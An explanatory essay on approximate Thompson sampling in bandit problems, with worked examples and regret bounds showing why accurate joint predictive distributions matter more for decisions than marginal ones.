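# Why approximate Thompson sampling depends on joint rather than marginal predictive distributions

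## Thompson sampling and the two kinds of prediction

Thompson sampling is a method for making repeated choices while learning which option is best. At each step, the decision-maker draws one plausible model of the world at random, with likelier models drawn more often, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. The result changes which models are plausible for the next draw. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, proposed the method for comparing medical treatments on small numbers of patients. Academics mostly ignored it until the 2010s, though a few rediscovered it independently. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that use the method.

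Thompson sampling draws a model at random from a probability distribution over models. For simple problems, a formula gives this distribution. For neural networks, computing it exactly is infeasible, so working systems draw from an approximation. Zheng Wen, Ian Osband, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues argued that the approximation needs to predict several outcomes together accurately, and that predicting each outcome accurately on its own is not enough.

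### The bandit problem and regret

The usual setting for Thompson sampling is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, sees only the reward of the action it picked, and tries to get a high total reward. In the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, each action gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. For example, the actions might be banner ads, with a reward of 1 for a click.

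The problem is hard because the agent's choices determine what data it gets. If the website never shows an ad, it gets no clicks on that ad, and so no evidence that the ad is worth showing.

Regret is the expected reward lost by not always taking the best action. If the best action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the agent takes one that yields it with probability 0.7, the regret for that step is 0.2. An agent that always takes the worse action has a total regret of 200 after a thousand steps, and the total keeps growing linearly. A good learner's regret per step falls towards zero.

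A greedy agent can easily get stuck on a bad action because it always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy agent on three actions that pay with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose it tries the worst action twice at the start and wins both times. Its estimate for that action settles near 0.7, while its estimates for the other two stay at the starting value of 0.5, so it keeps choosing the worst action. Averaged over ten thousand runs, the greedy agent's regret per step did not approach zero, while that of Thompson sampling did.

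A common fix is to act at random a small fraction of the time. This gets the agent unstuck, but it tries actions that are almost certainly bad as often as actions it hasn't tried enough to judge.

### Drawing a model and acting on it

Under Thompson's rule, a proportion P of patients get treatment 1, where P is the probability, given the evidence so far, that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, justified this choice by balancing two risks. If a proportion f of patients get treatment 1, the risk of giving it when it is worse is (1 − P) × f, and the risk of giving treatment 2 when it is worse is P × (1 − f). These risks are equal only when f = P.

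An agent can follow the rule by drawing from the posterior, without calculating P. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible environments after the data seen so far. Before any data, it is called the prior. An environment here is a list of every action's payoff rate. For the Bernoulli bandit, the Beta distribution is convenient. It covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every payoff rate is equally plausible. The procedure is as follows.

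1. Give every action a Beta(1, 1) distribution.
2. Draw one number at random from each action's distribution.
3. Take the action with the largest number.
4. If it pays, add 1 to that action's α; if not, add 1 to its β. Leave the other actions alone.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose two actions, A and B, both start with flat distributions, so Thompson sampling is equally likely to choose either on the first step. If it chooses A and A succeeds, A's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3, while B's stays flat, with mean 1/2. A greedy agent would choose A again. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, because a draw from the flat distribution exceeds a draw from Beta(2, 1) one third of the time. If it then chooses B and B fails, B's distribution becomes Beta(1, 2), and the probability of choosing B on the next step falls to 1/6. If B succeeds instead,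 the two actions are again equally likely to be chosen.

Thompson did this with ball bearings. For each treatment, he put one more ball in a cardboard box than the treatment had had trials, using white for treatment 1 and black for treatment 2. He shuffled the box, lined the balls up and counted each color from the left. Each treatment's target was one more ball than it had had failures, and the first treatment to reach its target won. In the example above, after A's success and B's failure, the box holds two white balls for A and two black ones for B, and B wins only if the first two balls are black. The chance of that is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as from the Beta draws. Thompson tested the method on treatments with invented failure rates. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, he used the worse one 5, 9, 7 and 5 times in four runs of 40 trials. With failure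 rates of 3/4 and 1/2, he used the worse one 23 and 14 times in two runs of 100 trials. He was pleased with the machine, though he called it "extremely crude".

The draw works because it picks each action with exactly the probability that the action is the best one, given what the agent knows. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Random experimenting would treat the second and third actions alike. Their average success rates are about the same, but the agent has enough data to rule out the second and not enough to rule out the third.

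Thompson sampling can choose an action because its posterior is high or because it is wide, and trying the action narrows its posterior. *Ballad* (2026) uses the same mechanism, with a distribution suited to numerical scores, to choose among language models during an automated search for heuristics. Exploration decreases automatically as the posteriors narrow. For Beta posteriors, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on total regret that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of steps.

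The number drawn in step 2 is a plausible payoff *rate*, not a plausible *payoff*. Russo and colleagues note that people often confuse the two. This is the distinction between the two kinds of prediction, and it matters for everything that follows.

### One toss and many tosses

A marginal prediction gives the probabilities of one outcome at one input, such as a 0.5 probability that an image shows a duck or a 0.07 probability that an ad gets a click. A joint prediction of order τ gives the probabilities of τ outcomes occurring together, at repeated or different inputs. An ordinary neural network classifier makes only marginal predictions. Getting a joint prediction from it requires multiplying the marginal ones, which assumes the outcomes are independent.

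*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin to show how much marginal and joint predictions can differ. One agent is sure that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, either always heads (probability 2/3) or always tails (probability 1/3). Both agents assign probability 1/3 to tails on the next toss. The first assigns probability (1/3)^τ to tails on all of the next τ tosses, while the second assigns 1/3 for any τ.

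| Tosses, all tails | Biased-coin agent | Trick-coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/243 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/59,049 | 1/3 |

Tests on single tosses cannot distinguish the agents, but the agents learn very differently from what they observe. After one tail, the trick-coin agent knows everything about the coin, while the biased-coin agent still gives tails a probability of 1/3.

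These two kinds of uncertainty are usually called aleatoric and epistemic. The biased-coin agent has only aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in outcomes that remains even when the environment is known. The trick-coin agent has only epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) cites the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can guess 20% from little data.

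*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each label probability 0.5. People may split evenly over the drawing, or the network may have seen too few examples. Predicting the labels that two people would give distinguishes these cases. If people split evenly, all four combinations have probability 0.25, and learning one person's label does not change the prediction for the next. If the network lacks data, rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck have probability 0.5 each, and seeing one label removes the uncertainty about the next.

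Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant when someone is forced to make a single decision. A bandit agent acts repeatedly, so the trick coin is worth tossing purely for the information.

The two terms have attracted criticism, some of it deserved. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found researchers using "epistemic uncertainty" for several different mathematical quantities, and argue that a two-way split cannot represent everything people want it to. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, criticizes the phrase "more data". His construction has two inputs. Labels at input 0 are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at input 1. All the training data come from input 0. More data from input 0 give no information about the hidden bit, however much one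 collects, but one label from input 1 reveals it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data one can collect.

This objection matters little in a bandit, because the agent chooses which data to collect. It even describes the greedy agent fairly well, whose uncertainty about the actions it neglects is epistemic but remains because the agent never collects the only kind of data that would remove it. The terms are also clear enough for a Bernoulli action. The spread of the posterior over the payoff rate is epistemic, and the randomness that remains when the rate is known is aleatoric.

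### Three objects under one phrase

"Accurate beyond the marginals" can refer to three different objects, which many arguments about Thompson sampling conflate.

| | Object | For two ads from one campaign |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Marginal prediction of an outcome | "The next visitor clicks on this ad with probability 0.07." |
| (b) | Per-action posterior over the mean reward | "This ad's click rate is probably between 2% and 15%." |
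| (c) | Full posterior, with its dependence across inputs | "If this ad does well, the other one probably does too." |

Each step up the table loses information. Considering one action of the full posterior by itself gives the per-action posterior, and averaging the per-action posterior gives the marginal prediction. Neither step can be reversed without further assumptions.

Thompson sampling can fail if the agent draws from the marginal prediction for the next reward instead of the posterior over the mean reward. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) work this out for Gaussian noise in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*. Suppose an action's mean reward has posterior variance v, and each reward adds noise of variance s. The marginal prediction for the next reward then has variance v + s, and v can't be determined from that total alone. An agent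 that draws from this prediction lets the noise affect every decision. After a million trials v is nearly zero but s is unchanged, so the agent keeps picking the worse action at a steady rate. Mittal and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling on one-step predictions can have linear regret even with only two actions, one uncertain and one whose reward is always zero.

Joint predictions of repeated outcomes at the *same* input separate v from s. In the bell-shaped case, the covariance between two future rewards of the same action is exactly v, because they share a mean but have independent noise. More generally, the noise averages out over a long simulated run of rewards from one action, so the run's average converges on the mean reward. The distribution of these averages across simulated runs is the per-action posterior. This rests on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that if the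 order of the outcomes in an infinite sequence does not affect its probability, the sequence behaves like independent draws at a fixed but unknown rate. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) uses the theorem to measure a sequence model's epistemic uncertainty from the variation in the futures it generates. An agent that can forecast long runs of rewards from one action therefore has (b), even if it does not store a posterior.

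The coin and the rabbit–duck drawing are both of this type, with one input and repeated outcomes. Neither involves (c), which appears only in joint predictions across different inputs.

Suppose an agent can choose between a familiar action that gives a reward of 1 half the time and ten new actions. It knows that either all ten new actions always give a reward of 1 or none ever does, with even odds. For each new action taken alone, the marginal prediction is 1/2, and the per-action posterior puts half its weight on "always" and half on "never". The full posterior contains only two possibilities, so an agent that samples from it will sooner or later try one new action, and that single trial shows whether all ten give rewards. A second agent has the same per-action beliefs but treats the ten actions as unrelated, so a failure with one teaches it nothing about the others. If the new actions never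 give a reward, the second agent tries all ten and has a regret of 5, compared with 0.5 for the first.

Dependence affects both the update and the draw in that example. In the update, it determines how a result at one action changes beliefs about another. In the draw, it determines whether the sampled payoff rates are high together. The wasteful agent gets both wrong, but it does badly because of the update. If something corrected all ten per-action posteriors after the first failure and the agent went on drawing them separately, it too would stop after that failure. So an agent can lack (c) when it draws and still do well, provided that (b) is right at every step.

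Russo and colleagues simulate a commuter learning which of 184,756 routes is fastest across a road network where weather and local traffic slow many roads at once. One version of Thompson sampling accounts for these shared delays. The other keeps a separate posterior for each road, as though delays were independent, and does substantially worse. But the second version also updates its per-road posteriors by the wrong rule, so the gap reflects errors in both (b) and (c).

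Some algorithms represent the objects separately by design. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes an algorithm for actions that share hidden factors. The algorithm stores one posterior over the shared factors and, for each action, a posterior conditional on them. In each round it draws the factors, then the actions' parameters. Each action's parameters, taken alone, are then a draw from their exact posterior (b), and the shared factors make the draws for different actions dependent (c).

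### Scoring a joint prediction

The standard measure of predictive accuracy in machine learning is the log-loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened, averaged over cases. The log-loss of order τ uses the probability the agent gave to a sequence of τ outcomes together, so it scores marginal predictions when τ = 1 and joint predictions when τ > 1.

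The theory uses the KL divergence, which is closely related to the log-loss and measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows. Wen and colleagues take P to be the prediction that exact inference would make from the same data. The KL divergence of order τ then differs from the log-loss of order τ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the agent, so the two rank agents identically. The log-loss can be estimated from test data alone, while the KL divergence requires the exact prediction.

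Suppose the trick-coin agent's beliefs are correct. At order 1, both agents have a log-loss of 0.64 nats and a KL divergence of zero. At order 10, the trick-coin agent's log-loss is still 0.64 nats, because the first toss determines the rest, but the biased-coin agent's is 6.37, because each extra toss adds another 0.64. Mittal and colleagues show that, in general, multiplying correct marginal predictions loses exactly the information that earlier outcomes carry about later ones. Now suppose the coin is an ordinary biased one. Then 4/9 of all pairs of tosses contain one head and one tail. The trick-coin agent gives such pairs probability zero, so its loss at order 2 is infinite.

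Wen and colleagues note that, under some technical conditions, the KL divergence of order τ approaches the divergence between the true and approximate posteriors over environments as τ grows. One condition is that the inputs are varied enough to cover everything. A long run of outcomes at one input tests (b) for that input, but testing (c) requires a long run across many inputs.

### The claim

*From Predictions to Decisions* supplied the theory, and *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) stated the claim most directly. Thompson sampling with an approximate posterior leads to good actions only if the samples give reasonably accurate joint predictions of outputs across inputs. Accurate marginal predictions are not enough. Among neural-network methods used in practice, those with better joint predictions tend to make better decisions.

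A counterexample can establish the first half of that claim, that marginal predictions fall short, by logic alone, but the second half depends on how particular networks behave on particular tasks. The phrase "across inputs" also refers to the full posterior (c), while the coin argument needs only the per-action posterior (b), so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

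## Worked examples in which equal marginals lead to different decisions

Marginal predictions are insufficient if two agents can predict each individual outcome identically and still get different results. Wen and colleagues give two problems where this happens, one with a bandit and one with films. A third problem, with many similar actions, tests a kind of error that theirs do not.

### One unknown action

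Wen and colleagues extend the coin example to a bandit with K actions. The agent knows that K − 1 of them pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The remaining action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. Every action therefore has the same marginal prediction, a 0.5 probability of paying 1 on the next try.

The best plan is to try the unknown action immediately. Its expected reward is 0.5, the same as the others', so trying it gives up no expected reward, and one try reveals its actual reward. The agent then takes that action forever if the reward is 1 and never again if it is 0. Its total regret is 0.5 if the reward is 0 and zero otherwise, or 0.25 on average.

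An agent that has only the marginal predictions can't tell which action is the unknown one. If it chooses at random among K actions that look equally good, it picks the unknown one with probability 1/K at each step, so on average it first takes K − 1 known actions and learns nothing from them. The resulting loss depends on which case the agent is in.

- If the unknown action always pays 1, each known action taken before it loses 0.5, for a total of (K − 1)/2.
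- If the unknown action always pays 0, the known actions were the best ones anyway, and the agent loses 0.5 once, when it hits the unknown action.

The average of the two is (K − 1)/4 + 1/4, which is K/4.

Thompson sampling draws a payoff rate for the unknown action, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and compares it with the known rate of 0.5. It therefore tries the unknown action with probability 1/2 at each step, regardless of how many other actions there are, so on average it takes one known action first. Its expected regret is 0.5 whether or not the unknown action pays. With K = 1000, the agent with only marginal predictions has an expected regret of 250.

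The figure of K/4 depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that tries the actions in order, without repeats, finds the unknown one in half the time, and its regret is (K + 1)/8, or about 125 for K = 1000. An agent that always breaks ties in favor of the same action will probably keep choosing a known one, so its regret is linear. An agent that draws the next *reward* for each action, the mistake that Mittal and colleagues analyzed, also has linear regret. Even after it has learned that the unknown action always gives a reward of 1, it draws a 1 for about half of the other actions too. If it breaks those ties at random, it takes the right action about once every 500 steps when K = 1000, and never improves.

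*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* points out that predicting two rewards at a time is enough to find the unknown action, because two rewards from a known action match only half the time, while two from the unknown action always match. The product of the unknown action's marginal predictions has a KL divergence from the correct joint prediction of 0 for one reward and 0.69 nats for two.

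But these are repeated rewards from one action, and the actions are independent of each other. The losing agent lacks the per-action posterior, object (b), and giving each action its own independent posterior solves the problem completely. The example therefore proves that marginal predictions do not suffice, but it has no bearing on whether an agent needs accurate predictions *across* inputs.

It also doesn't show that good decisions require accurate joint predictions, which the 2023 paper describes as both necessary and sufficient for good decisions in bandits. Suppose an agent wrongly gives the unknown action a 0.9 probability of always paying. Its joint and marginal predictions are both wrong, yet Thompson sampling with these beliefs has an expected regret of 0.28, compared with 0.5 for the exact version, because an optimistic agent tries the unknown action sooner.

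Wen and colleagues also mention a more extreme case, in which one action gives no reward but reveals the whole environment. Good marginal predictions of each action's reward give an agent no reason to take it. Exact Thompson sampling wouldn't take it either, because it is not the best action under any draw. Joint predictions contain the information needed to see that the action is worth taking, but an agent needs a rule other than Thompson sampling to use it.

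### Many actions with one shared mean

The per-action posterior is no longer enough when actions depend on each other. In an invented example, a safe action has a mean reward of exactly 0, and N risky actions all share one unknown mean reward. The agent's posterior for that shared mean is a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The risky actions might be N versions of one untested product.

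An agent that samples from the full posterior draws one number for all the risky actions and takes a risky action if that number is above 0. This happens 16% of the time, which is the probability that the risky actions are better than the safe one.

Now suppose the agent independently draws a number for each risky action from the same normal distribution. Each draw has the correct distribution on its own, but the agent acts on the largest, which is usually high when there are many draws. The probability that all N draws fall below 0 is 0.84^N, which is 0.18 for N = 10 and practically zero for N = 100.

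| Number of risky actions | Takes a risky action, one shared draw | Takes a risky action, separate draws | Regret on the first step, shared draw | Regret on the first step, separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 16% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 16% | over 99.99% | 0.24 | 1.08 |

An agent that knew the shared mean would earn 0.08 more on average than one that always took the safe action, so the safe action has an expected regret of 0.08. A risky action's average reward is 1 lower than the safe action's, so its expected regret is 1.08.

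Separate draws would be right if the risky actions were independent. The best of 100 independent means from this distribution averages about 1.5, so searching for it would be worthwhile. The per-action posteriors are the same in both situations, so the agent needs to know the dependence between actions to decide whether to search.

How long the mistake lasts depends on how the agent updates its beliefs. Suppose that each reward has noise with standard deviation 1, that the agent correctly applies each result to all the risky actions, and that the posterior mean stays at −1. With N = 100, an agent that draws each action's value separately chooses a risky action 90% of the time after three risky trials, 13% after eight and 0.3% after fifteen. It therefore takes perhaps ten risky actions before it nearly stops choosing them. If the noise standard deviation is ten times larger, the same decline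 takes a hundred times as many trials. An agent that also updates each action separately does much worse, because it has to rule out all hundred risky actions one at a time.

Both agents make the same joint prediction for ten rewards from a single risky action. Their joint predictions differ only when the test consists of one reward from each of ten risky actions. In that case, with noise of standard deviation 1, the KL divergence of the separate-draw agent is 2.3 nats.

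Practical systems have a strong reason to keep actions separate, because separate posteriors avoid most of the memory and computation that a full joint posterior requires. According to *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, with K actions and d parameters for each, a joint posterior takes memory proportional to K²d² and time proportional to K³d³ for each update. A thousand actions with ten parameters each would require around a hundred million stored numbers and a trillion operations per update.

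Thompson sampling can keep trying new actions for too long even when the actions are independent and the posterior is exact. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers a very large number of independent actions, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and revealed by a single try. Thompson sampling keeps trying new actions because there is almost certainly a better one among those left, and it loses about 0.5 per step. An agent that settled for the first action above 0.9 would need about ten tries to find it. In the shared-mean problem, the agent with separate draws behaves as if it faced independent actions like these.

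Assuming too much dependence can also lead to poor decisions. Russo and Van Roy describe a website choosing among a huge number of ads. An ad's revenue depends partly on features it shares with other ads, such as a celebrity's picture, and partly on something specific to that ad. If an agent saves effort by modeling only the features and treating the rest as noise, Thompson sampling can converge on poor ads, because the agent attributes a consistent difference between two similar ads to chance.

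### Two films for one customer

In the film example from Wen and colleagues, a recommender shows a customer two of four films and succeeds if the customer likes at least one. The customer is one of two equally likely types, and the recommender doesn't know which. The example involves no learning over time.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A likes it with probability | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
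| Type B likes it with probability | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Marginal prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal predictions. A recommender that picks them fails when the customer dislikes both, which has probability 0.27 × 0.50, or 13%, for either type of customer. Films 1 and 2 have lower marginal predictions, but they are the best pair because every customer is almost certain to like one of them.

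Multiplying marginal predictions ranks the pairs in the wrong order. It gives films 1 and 2 a success probability of 0.75, when the true value is nearly 1, and films 3 and 4 a probability of 0.85, when the true value is 0.87. A correct posterior for each film taken alone gives the same wrong answer, because it leaves out the fact that a customer who dislikes film 1 is almost certain to like film 2. This is a dependence across inputs, object (c). For a customer of known type, liking one film is independent of liking another, so the dependence comes entirely from not knowing the type.

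Thompson sampling would do badly here too, even with an exact posterior. It would draw a type, say A, and recommend the best pair for that type, films 1 and 3. A type A customer would like film 1, but a type B customer would like one of the two only half the time, so the recommendation would succeed 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the two films with the best marginal predictions. Thompson sampling bases each choice on a single draw, so it can't hedge between types within that choice. It helps only if the customer comes back and the recommender learns from the first reaction. The film example is therefore good evidence that joint predictions matter for choosing a set, but it isn't evidence about Thompson sampling.

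Wen and colleagues admit that the example "labours an obvious point", and researchers on document search had argued over the same point for decades. Their usual rule was to rank documents by the probability that each is relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the rule holds only under certain assumptions, and attributed its failures to judging each document independently of the rest. Li and Zhang (2013), in *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents*, retell W. S. Cooper's counterexample. Each of nine documents satisfies the same 100 users, and only a tenth document satisfies another 50. Ranking by individual probability puts the tenth document last, so users look through four documents on average. Moving it to second place cuts the average to 1.33.

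Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, tested a remedy on real queries. Their method chooses the most likely document first, then chooses each later one as though the user had found all the earlier documents irrelevant. On standard test collections, it found at least one relevant document more often than the usual ranking, and the difference was statistically significant. In the film example, however, it misses the best pair because it starts with film 3 or 4, and no second film then brings the success probability above 0.87. A computer can check all six pairs of four films, but Chen and Karger note that finding the exact optimum is intractable in general, so the search can be hard even with good joint predictions.

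Drug discovery involves the same kind of choice at a larger scale, because laboratories make and test compounds in batches. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, choose each batch by criteria such as the expected strength of its best compound, which favor compounds that are unlikely to fail together. On synthetic data, their model variants had similar marginal log-losses but clearly different joint ones. They then searched 46,000 compounds for inhibitors of EGFR, a cancer-related protein. The variant with the best joint predictions needed a fifth as many rounds as a greedy method to find an equally strong top compound. The two methods differed in their selection rules as well as their predictions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the predictions. Many of the compounds were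 synthetic, and their labels came from a statistical model.

### Decisions that need only marginal predictions

The numbers in these problems were chosen to make the marginal predictions misleading, so the problems don't show how often such cases arise with neural networks. Small changes to the problems also remove the difficulty.

In the bandit with one unknown action, an agent with one step left can choose at random and lose nothing, because every action has an expected reward of 0.5. With two steps left, trying the unknown action first gives an expected total of 1.25, against 1 for staying with known actions. Each further step adds 0.25 to the gap. An agent with only one choice left to make among the safe and risky actions should take the safe one, and it can work this out from the marginal predictions alone.

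The best pair of films also depends on the goal. If the recommender wants the customer to like as many films as possible, it should choose films 3 and 4. The expected number liked is 1.23, against 1 for films 1 and 2, and this number is the sum of the individual probabilities whatever the dependence between the films. Chen and Karger make the same point about search results: ranking by individual probability maximizes the expected number of relevant documents, but fails when one relevant document is enough.

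*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists refusing to decide, delaying, and gathering information among the cases where the source of uncertainty matters. For refusal, whether the source matters depends on what happens next. If a classifier can pass a case to a human at a fixed cost, marginal predictions are enough, because it should pass the case on whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds that cost. If refusing means ordering another test, the classifier also needs to predict how the result would change its answer, and marginal predictions of the label don't contain that information.

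## What accurate joint predictions guarantee

Wen and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, an agent with accurate joint predictions will do well, first for a single decision and then for a version of Thompson sampling. This doesn't follow from examples in which marginal predictions fail. Wen and colleagues also prove a result about what an agent has to remember.

### A single decision

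Suppose an agent predicts τ outcomes, chooses an action, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcomes. An example is choosing two films for a customer. If the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its approximate prediction, its expected reward is at most √(2 × KL) lower than if it had used the exact prediction, where KL is the divergence of order τ. For example, a divergence of 0.005 nats limits the loss to 0.1.

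The proof uses the total variation distance δ between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the distributions. Replacing one distribution with the other changes the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 by at most δ.

Under the approximate prediction, the agent's chosen action looks at least as good as the truly best action. Switching to the exact prediction can raise the best action's value by at most δ and lower the chosen action's value by at most δ, so the chosen action is worse by at most 2δ, which is at most √(2 × KL). The published proof skips the step for the chosen action and uses a looser inequality for the best one, but it gives the same bound.

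The guarantee is weak when the error is large. In the film problem, multiplying the marginal predictions for the four films gives a prediction with a KL divergence of 0.75 nats from the correct one. The formula then gives an upper bound of 1.2 on the loss, which is more than the largest possible loss, while the actual loss was 0.13.

The result also holds for τ = 1, so accurate marginal predictions guarantee good decisions whenever the reward depends on a single outcome. However, the result applies only to a one-time decision based on existing predictions. A bandit agent's choices also determine what it learns, so the bandit setting requires a different argument.

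### What an agent has to remember

The result about memory applies to an agent that makes only marginal predictions and does not choose its data. The agent receives inputs and labels one pair at a time and predicts each label before seeing it. Its score is the sum of the KL divergences of these predictions. After each pair, it updates its parameters using only the old parameters, the new pair and the step number, like a neural network that takes one training step on each new example.

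An agent needs more than its current marginal predictions to update them correctly. Suppose the inputs are two coins, A and B, and before any tosses every rate of heads is equally plausible for each. In one history, ten tosses of coin A gave five heads. In another, ten tosses of coin B gave five heads. In either history, the correct prediction for each coin is 1/2. But if the next toss is of coin A and lands heads, the prediction for A should rise to 0.54 in the first history and to 0.67 in the second. An agent that stored only the two predictions can't tell which update to make.

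Wen and colleagues use mutual information to measure what the agent has to keep. Mutual information is the number of nats by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the agent's total loss from step t to the end is at most ε nats, then its parameters at step t contain all but at most ε nats of the information that the past data hold about the joint distribution of the remaining labels.

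The proof relies on the chain rule, by which the log-loss on a sequence equals the sum of the losses on its items, each predicted after seeing the earlier ones. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (2022) uses this identity to distinguish the marginal loss, which measures how a fixed model performs on new data, from the joint loss, which measures how well the model adapts as data arrive. In the theorem, every later set of parameters comes from the parameters at step t and the labels seen since. A joint prediction made from the parameters at step t can therefore be at least as accurate as the agent's successive single predictions, whose total loss is at most ε. The error of that joint prediction equals the information that the parameters have lost.

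In the simplest case, a coin is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. The first toss carries 0.69 nats of information about all the others. An agent that forgets the result predicts 1/2 for the second toss and incurs a log loss of 0.69 nats. If it remembers the second result, it loses nothing afterward.

The theorem is less informative about agents that store their data. Wen and colleagues note that the parameters may include the whole dataset, in which case the agent trivially retains everything. The reinforcement-learning agent in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* keeps past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. An agent with a complete buffer would satisfy the theorem even if its network made terrible joint predictions, because the theorem limits what the agent may forget but places no requirement on its predictions.

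### Thompson sampling with imagined outcomes

Wen and colleagues analyze a bandit agent that can simulate outcomes but has no explicit posterior. The bandit has K actions with rewards of 0 or 1, and the prior may include any dependence between the actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Imagine a table of outcomes with τ rows and a column for each action, drawn from its joint prediction.
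2. Treat the imagined table as if it were real data, and draw a set of payoff rates from the exact posterior given that table and the original prior.
3. Take the action with the highest drawn rate.
4. Observe the reward and update the parameters that produce the predictions.

Suppose τ is 100, the prior is flat and independent for each action, and an action's imagined column contains 63 successes. Its payoff rate in step 2 is then drawn from Beta(64, 38). The real history affects this draw only through the predictions in step 1. When the predictions are exact and τ is very large, the imagined table determines the rates almost completely, and the procedure approaches ordinary Thompson sampling.

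With a small τ, the agent's draws vary more than its uncertainty justifies. After thousands of trials, an agent may be nearly certain that an action succeeds 60% of the time. With τ = 10, it still simulates ten outcomes and infers the rate from those alone, so under a flat prior its draws have a standard deviation of nearly 0.2, which more real data would not reduce.

If the agent's predicted table has an expected KL divergence of at most ε from the correct one at every step, the total regret after T steps satisfies

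Regret(T) ≤ √(½ × K × T × ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T.

The first term is the regret bound that Russo and Van Roy proved in 2016 for exact Thompson sampling. Per step, it shrinks as T grows. The second term is the regret added by simulating only τ rows, and the third is the regret added by simulating them inaccurately. Both are added at every step, so the bound grows linearly in T unless τ grows and ε shrinks.

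The divergence here covers the whole table, across actions as well as down the rows, so it includes both errors in the dependence between actions (object (c)) and errors in each action's own posterior. In the shared-mean problem, an agent that drew the risky actions' rewards separately would have a large ε even though its predictions for each column alone were perfect.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the agent's action with a learning target, a concept from *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021). A learning target is something the agent might try to learn about the environment, and it can be simpler than the environment itself. The paper bounds regret using the information needed to learn the target, the regret that remains after learning it, and how efficiently the agent trades regret for information.

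Here the target is an action defined by a hypothetical table of τ outcomes per action, drawn from the *true* environment. Given only that table, a set of payoff rates is drawn from the posterior, and the target is the best action under those rates. The proof first bounds the target's regret relative to the best action in the true environment, then the agent's regret relative to the target.

Given the table, the true rates and the drawn rates are two independent draws from the same distribution. With τ outcomes of an action, its true and drawn rates differ by at most 1/√(2τ) on average. Summing over the K actions gives the K/√(2τ) in the bound.

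The comparison between the agent and the target uses the information ratio, a step's squared expected regret divided by the information the step yields. As *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) explains, an agent has a small ratio if it keeps regret low, gains a lot of information, or both.

Suppose first that the agent picks each action with exactly the probability that the action is the target. Its expected regret is then the average amount by which learning that an action is the target would raise that action's expected reward. If this increase is large, observing the action's reward must also reveal information about which action is the target, and Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on how much. Combining the bounds for all K actions shows that the ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is at most K/2.

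An approximate agent picks actions with slightly different probabilities from the target's. But it gets its action from the imagined table by the same procedure that produces the target from the real table, and applying the same procedure to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence between the action probabilities is therefore at most ε, so by Pinsker's inequality the extra loss is at most √(2ε) per step.

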